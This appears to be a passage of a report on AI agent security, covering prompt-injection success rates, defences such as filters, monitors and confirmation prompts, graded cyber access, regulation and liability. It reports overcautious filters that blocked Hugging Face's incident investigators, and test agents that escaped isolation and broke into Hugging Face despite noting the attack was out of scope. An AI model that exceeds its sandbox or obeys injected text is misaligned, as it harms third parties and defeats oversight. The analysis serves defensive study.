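| Anthropic's browser test, without added filters | 8.0% | Attacks by an automatic attacker that adapts |
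| Gray Swan's benchmark, one attempt | 4.7% | Attacks chosen for their strength |
| RedTeamCUA, whole tasks | 83% | 46 tests chosen because earlier agents had failed them |

The browser figure comes from Anthropic and the benchmark figure from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. None of the four figures measures the chance that an ordinary web page will hijack an ordinary user's agent. In the competition, participants could read the agent's conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action they wanted. Real attackers seldom have either advantage, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper limit for a single exchange.

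Newer models resist these attacks much better. In September, Anthropic reported that attacks from an updated version of Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of single attempts, and in 1.0% of cases when the attacker had 15 attempts. OpenAI reported 15-attempt success rates of 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol on a nearly identical set. The companies used different safeguards, so the gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra is approximate.

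OpenAI also tested whether agents obey messages left by other agents. It gave them a browsing task on a machine with a simulated message board, where messages encouraged them to disclose private information and take other improper actions. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

*INFUSE* (2026), an academic benchmark from October, reports less encouraging results for a wider range of models. Attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average and also made agents worse at their ordinary tasks. They succeeded more often against GPT-5 (26.3%) than against the newer GPT-5.4 (12.6%) or the much smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%), so a more capable model is not always safer.

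### What repeated attempts do

If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63%. Cutting the chance per attempt to 0.1% lowers that to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts would bring it back to 63%.

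Measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts:

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5, graphical interface | 2.5% | 200 | 99% | 43% |
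| Claude Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.18% | 200 | 30% | 7% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's February system card, and the last two rows from Anthropic's September one.

The formula's estimate is too high because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If attacks work 2% of the time on one task and never on another, the average success rate is 1%, and the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The actual chance is 87% on the first task and zero on the second, which averages 43%. The Opus 5 result is an extreme case, since all five successes in 2,800 attempts came from one of the 14 scenarios.

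A determined attacker who learns from failures can also do better than the formula predicts. The competition offers some evidence that persistence helps, because successes kept accumulating roughly in proportion to attempts. Outside a test, though, each failure may alert the victim.

Attackers who don't care whom they hit avoid that problem by trying once on each of many people. If a malicious email hijacks 0.1% of the agents that read it, it will hijack about ten out of 10,000 on average. But many of those agents may run the same model and react the same way, so the attacker could also hijack none of them, or a great many at once.

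### Defences and what they cost

**Training** teaches the model to recognise when outside text gives instructions it has no authority to give. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automatic attacker. On a copy of the competition's scenarios, OpenAI found that GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human testers. With Astra, the share of attacks that failed on OpenAI's own test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which made successful attacks about 18 times rarer. Those attacks came from the same kind of attacker that OpenAI used in training, so Gray Swan's results are the better guide to unfamiliar attacks. Training that goes too far would make an agent distrust the installation guide its user told it to follow.

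Filters check text before the model acts on it, or check an action before the harness carries it out. Anthropic's "auto mode" does both. In a September test of 110 browser scenarios, attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in ten scenarios without these filters and in none with them. By the rule given in the previous section, the true rate with filters could still be as high as almost 3%. The attacks had also been written against an older model. Separate detection tools did worse in RedTeamCUA, where the best caught 30% of the attacks.

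Filters require extra computing and can block innocent material, such as a security newsletter that quotes an attack. They can also interfere with one another. In Anthropic's hardest coding test, an automatic attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios and made 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1 without injection filters. With them on, it succeeded in 13% of attempts and at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Every success without injection filters occurred when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in place of Fable 5.1, which happens when a different filter suspects a cybersecurity risk. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

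Confirmation gives the user a chance to stop a consequential action, such as a payment. RedTeamCUA reports a 7.6% failure rate for Operator if the user stops the attack whenever a warning or a relevant request for approval appears, and 31% if the user approves everything. The defence therefore depends on people reading each request, which becomes less likely the more requests they get. An agent that needs approval during the night also has to wait until morning.

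OpenAI measured how confirmation affects accidental harm at work, such as an unauthorised purchase, rather than how it affects attacks. Telling Sol when to ask for confirmation cut its rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, perhaps because it was already careful.

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage an attacker can do if other defenses fail. An agent comparing hotel prices does not need access to the user's email, and without it the agent cannot forward private messages. But if the travel dates are in an old booking email, the user then has to find them and copy them in. Narrower instructions also help. Liao and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often when the user's request left the agent less to decide.

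A stricter defence is to keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. One model plans the steps from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no tools, reads the web page and may return only a fixed kind of answer, such as a price or a date. The first model never sees the page, so text on the page cannot add a step to the plan. The page can still give a false price, however. The design also works much better for tasks whose steps are known in advance than for tasks in which each screen determines the next click. It cannot fully protect an agent that must do whatever a colleague's email asks, because the email has to influence what the agent does.

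### Can better models solve the problem?

The argument for a solution inside the model is that failure rates have fallen quickly. After Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, The Decoder reported that no attack had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and suggested that the model might have solved prompt injection in browsers. Opus 4.6's ability to spot attacks in RedTeamCUA also shows that resistance can improve along with skill. Unlike a fixed list of forbidden phrases, a model that understands why a recipe site has no authority over fonts can apply the same judgement to an attack it has never seen.

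OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Liao and colleagues trace the weakness to language models' inability to reliably tell a user's instructions from untrusted data. Training makes this mistake rarer but doesn't eliminate it, and attackers keep looking for the cases that remain.

Updated tests support the sceptics on this point. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time in July and 4.8% in September, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic had also changed which of its general filters were on, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks often work on several models. Those that worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the others. They conclude that developers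 need defences in the surrounding system as well as in the model.

Part of the disagreement is about what "solved" means. A company that insures customers against fraud can accept a small, known failure rate, as banks do with stolen cards. A security engineer wants an agent that resists attacks even when the attacker knows the system and keeps trying. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding test without added safeguards, but on a graphical interface 200 attempts were usually enough to break it. Fable 5.1's failure rate of 0.07% on graphical interfaces may be low enough for comparing hotel prices. For an agent with an administrator's password to a hospital network, one successful attack could be a disaster, so the limits on what the agent can do need to work even when the model is fooled.

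## What do developers and governments do to prevent misuse, and does it work?

AI companies protect their services with several layers of safeguards, which blocked most harmful requests in the companies' own recent tests. These safeguards do much less against an attacker with a stolen account, and nothing against one who runs an open-weight model on private hardware. Governments have started to regulate the companies, but the newest powers and laws are largely untried.

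### From login to police report

Someone who wants a commercial agent to break into an accountancy firm meets the company's safeguards in roughly this order:

| Safeguard | What the company can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and account checks | Name and payment details | The user's intentions, or a thief using the account |
| Trained refusal | The request, and the files and screens the model receives | Whether the owner of the target gave permission |
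| Automatic filters | Requests, replies and sometimes the model's internal activity | An ordinary-looking step in a harmful plan |
| Review of whole sessions | Patterns across many steps | Work done by hand or with another company's model |
| Bans | The history of an account | The same person returning under another name |
| Reports to victims and police | Targets that appear in the records | Victims whom the records do not identify |

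Identity checks on ordinary accounts are light. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A developer may know even less about people who use its model through another firm's product. OpenAI lets such firms label each end user's requests, so it can act against one person without cutting off the whole firm.

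OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, and tested this with requests that attack software had written to defeat earlier models. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of those about cybersecurity, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra because the test was built around older models' weaknesses. But half of the requests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise those. OpenAI can also switch Astra to a stricter setting for accounts that look risky. In that setting, Astra refuses most work that is useful for both attack and defence.

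OpenAI's automatic filters work in stages. A fast filter first checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model determines whether to block the reply. For higher-risk uses, another filter monitors the model's internal activity and can pause a reply midway while a second check runs. Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable 5 also work in two stages, according to SC Media.

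A second stage helps because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a filter catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. If a slower check then confirmed 95% of the flagged harmful requests and cleared 95% of the harmless ones, most blocked requests would still be harmless, but the system would block about 500 of those instead of 9,999, while still blocking 94 harmful requests.

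In a post about Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of a water supply | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Listing public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, block a large share |
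| Benign | Secure coding, installing updates, log analysis | Allow |

Anthropic blocks part of the third group as a safety margin, so that a user who gets slightly past the filter reaches only work that is unlikely to do harm. Fraud and scams fall outside these filters, although separate ones cover some related misuse. That gap matters for agents that operate a desktop, because an agent can file a thousand false refund claims without using an exploit.

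A filter that checks requests one at a time can miss harm spread over many steps, as the AgentHazard results showed. OpenAI assumes that attackers will divide their work among sessions, accounts and products, so it examines more of the history for users it considers high-risk. It has also added a monitor that analyzes an agent's reasoning and actions together and can pause the run. The monitor checks whether agents depart from their users' instructions, so an agent that obeys a criminal might not trigger it. Because the monitor runs alongside the agent, some harm can also happen before it intervenes.

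When reviewers find a pattern of abuse, OpenAI may restrict the account, invite the user to apply for verified access, or ban them. It calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" because some of the people it flags are defenders. During the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them over about ten days, while notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. Sometimes the victim goes to law enforcement first. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company had reported its July intrusion when it did not know whose agents were responsible.

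How hard these layers are to defeat depends on the attacker. Four outside firms tested Astra's safeguards and found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own testers, who could see the model's reasoning and the filters' rules, did find new ones, and the company added protections against them. Attackers have bypassed the safeguards on commercial models in real intrusions.

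Multiplying the layers' failure rates understates how many hostile requests get through. If a model complied with 8.5% of hostile requests and a filter missed 10%, multiplying would give 0.85%. But wording that hides a request's purpose from the model may also hide it from the filter, so both can fail on the same requests. In biology, OpenAI trains refusals and filters separately to reduce this overlap.

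All these figures measure blocked requests in tests, not prevented attacks. Refusals slowed some of the novices in RAND's trial and in the Talos logs, but the attacker in the OALABS case encountered few refusals.

### Graded access

A bank's security team and a thief may make the same request, so developers have begun to verify who is asking and loosen safeguards for users they trust.

When Astra launched on 3 September, it would review and patch code for ordinary customers, but OpenAI said the model would refuse more advanced work, such as writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Because of the model's "Critical" rating, only a small group of testers had wider access at first. OpenAI planned to extend that access through Daybreak, its programme for defenders.

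OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak's two tiers. Blue gives approved people and organisations the general models with looser safeguards, for work such as finding flaws, analysing malware and responding to incidents. Red adds models trained for security work, which members can use for authorised vulnerability research and attack testing. OpenAI verifies members' identities, monitors their use and requires legal declarations. Since 1 September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that prevents a thief from getting in with a stolen password alone.

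OpenAI measured how much work Astra completed with and without Blue access:

| Type of work | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing proof-of-concept exploits | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Advanced offensive requests | – | 3.5% |

Blue also raised the completion rate for finding, analysing and patching flaws to 100%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised Red model, completed 95.0% of the advanced offensive requests. The model's refusals therefore do little to prevent misuse by people with Red access, and prevention depends almost entirely on whom OpenAI admits and how closely it monitors them.

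Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can join |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users each |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users each |

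Individuals must show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations in the upper two tiers must confirm they run background checks, and Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government. Members generally have to let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. Every tier prohibits extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data.

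Developers can also offer a model's abilities without giving users direct access to it. Since August, large customers have been able to use a separate product in which Claude Mythos 5 scans their own code. They receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes but cannot give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk because it lets a malicious user try to steer the model.

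When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early use of its strongest models, it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. About a week later, it released Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. Anthropic says it had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before launch, and that US government testers agreed the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

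### When filters stop the defenders

Blunt filters can hinder defenders, as they did after the July intrusion at Hugging Face. The company's investigators wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruding agents. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked their requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code, because the filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026) identifies the commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable.

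Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and Hugging Face did not have to send the stolen credentials in the logs to another company. It did not criticize the existence of safeguards, but advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an incident.

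By Anthropic's published categories, this was a mistake rather than a policy, because they list log analysis and incident response as benign uses and describe any blocks there as likely false positives. The mistake is hard to avoid because an investigator's logs contain the same commands that a filter looks for. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many other defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

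Verified access would help defenders, but only if they arrange it in time. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense applications within two days. The agents were inside Hugging Face's servers for about two days, so a company that applied when it detected a similar attack might not get an answer until the intruders were leaving. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its own programme.

### Do defenders or attackers gain more?

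Early access is meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have models good enough to find them. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* argues that defenders have an advantage because they can give agents direct access to their code, and because they can use the strongest models while attackers rely on open-weight ones.

Results from Glasswing's first month support part of this. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Customers using a separate Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

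Agents can help with ordinary maintenance too. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes asking an agent to check his personal website for weaknesses. It found 13 in about 15 minutes, then spent an hour fixing them, partly by clicking through the hosting company's control panel in his browser. The agent was using the same skill that the desktop tests measure, but for defence. This is a single anecdote from the maker of the product, but many small organisations have nobody to do this work.

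The case against is that finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and its figures from 22 May show where the work piled up:

| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

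The reported total includes some flaws whose severity only the model had assessed, so the rows are not a strict sequence. Still, maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, puts the share at about 6%, or 97 of 1,596 flaws, but that larger total probably includes less serious ones.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that so few flaws had been patched and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details others would need to judge. He also disputed that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic says the number is low because many reports were new, its count missed some patches, and the maintainers, often volunteers, were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

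By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models, which is long enough for a normal repair cycle, but a backlog of repairs can take up that time. Patches also create a risk, because attackers can sometimes work out a flaw by studying the fix and then use it against everyone who has not updated.

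Early access therefore seems to help organisations most when they control their own code and can fix it quickly. It seems to help volunteers and companies that postpone updates less, although the figures date from May and later fixes may have narrowed the gap. Funding could help. Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits for open-source security, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offers defenders $1 billion in credits.

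But better flaw-finding would not have stopped many of the attacks described earlier. The FortiGate attacker and the agents that attacked Taiwan both exploited weak passwords. Anthropic advises defenders to use older measures too, such as a second proof of identity at login and thorough record-keeping, which help even when a patch is late.

### Open-weight models and stolen accounts

Every safeguard in the first table depends on a company controlling the user's access to the model. When someone runs an open-weight model on private hardware, no company can see or filter the requests or close the account. The model may still have been trained to refuse, but its developer cannot update that training on copies already downloaded. Several open-weight models also refused almost nothing in the tests described earlier.

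The same freedom let Hugging Face investigate the intrusion into its systems, so withdrawing open-weight models would also hurt defenders, and it would not remove existing copies. Safeguards on closed models therefore mainly delay attackers, by limiting them to models some months behind the best.

When attackers use stolen access, as both the OALABS attacker and the hacktivist did, the company still runs the model but mistakes them for legitimate customers. Banning a stolen account punishes the victim, and the thief moves on to another account.

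Graded access makes some accounts especially worth stealing. An attacker who took over a Red Team account would get past the identity check and most of the refusals. OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for. Anthropic requires members who use API keys to replace them at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. From 15 December, its Defense tier will no longer accept long-lived keys. These rules do not stop approved employees from misusing their own access, so companies also restrict the permitted uses and keep records.

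### The rules for developers

The European Union has the broadest powers. Its rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

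The first test of these powers concerns the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission's AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models.

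On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month. Faisal (2026) notes in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that the decision may slip into January. Two days later, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

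Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some argue that its research exemption covers the tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

The companies can argue that they were running laboratory tests and never meant to reach the outside world. That argument is strongest for OpenAI's unreleased model, which most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident used, and weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, which were already on the market. The Commission could also point to Article 55, which requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks from development as well as use.

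In the United States, three states have passed laws for large developers:

| Law | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
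| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

The first two rows are based on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which also says that New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the Illinois audit requirement the first of its kind in a state law.

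These laws work mainly through disclosure. They may expose a company that ignores its own safety plan, but they do not require filters to meet a minimum strength or cover attackers who use downloaded models. Reporting deadlines help only if the developer knows its model is involved. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible.

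A bill in Congress has a gap much like the one in dispute in Europe. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their strongest models on a government order. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face incident, but the bill might not have required anyone to report it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the reporting duty excludes events during structured testing.

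The federal government's strongest action so far was its June export-control order against Anthropic. Officials acted after Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, three days after the model's release. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that weaker models could find the same flaws. It trained a new filter that stops the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

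The government lifted the controls on 30 June, leaving what Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called a fragile truce. Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4, based on four questions:

- How far does the bypass take an attacker beyond existing tools?
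- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to use?
- How easily can others find it?

A bypass scores zero if the answer to the first question is "not at all", however dramatic its output looks. Revealing a now-famous flaw would have scored highly before anyone knew of it, but would score zero today. The scale is still a draft, and Anthropic has an interest in how it treats bypasses of Anthropic's own models.

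### Who is legally responsible?

When a person gives an agent a criminal goal, that person's legal responsibility is fairly clear, and the practical problem is finding them. The people behind JadePuffer and the Hermes attacks did not type every command, but they chose to attack, and an agent is a tool, like a conventional script.

The Hugging Face case is harder because nobody at OpenAI meant to attack the company. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised. The agents wrote that their attack was out of scope, but an agent is not a legal person, and its written reasoning does not establish what any employee knew or intended.

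A negligence claim does not require that intention. The victim would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused the damage. To support such a claim, the victim could point out that OpenAI ran the agents without its usual filters and restarted some tests three days after an outage had revealed a weakness. OpenAI could respond that it had tried to isolate the agents and that they escaped through a previously unknown flaw. A court may have to weigh these points, since Bot Mutiny lists a Hugging Face lawsuit among the cases involving OpenAI's agents.

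DeepLearning.AI's article argues that "whoever removes known safety measures owns what happens next." This is a reasonable moral rule for a laboratory, but it fits other cases less well. Suppose an accountancy firm tells an agent to collect overdue records, and the agent enters a client's system with a password it found in an old email. The firm set the task, the developer trained the agent to persist, and the client left the password exposed. Contracts may divide the cost between the firm and the developer, but the client may not have signed them.

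From 9 December 2026, Europe's new product liability rules will ease part of this problem by treating software as a product, so an injured person can claim for damage from a defect without proving negligence. But the rules protect only individuals and don't cover data used for professional purposes, so a company in Hugging Face's position would still have to rely on contract or negligence claims.
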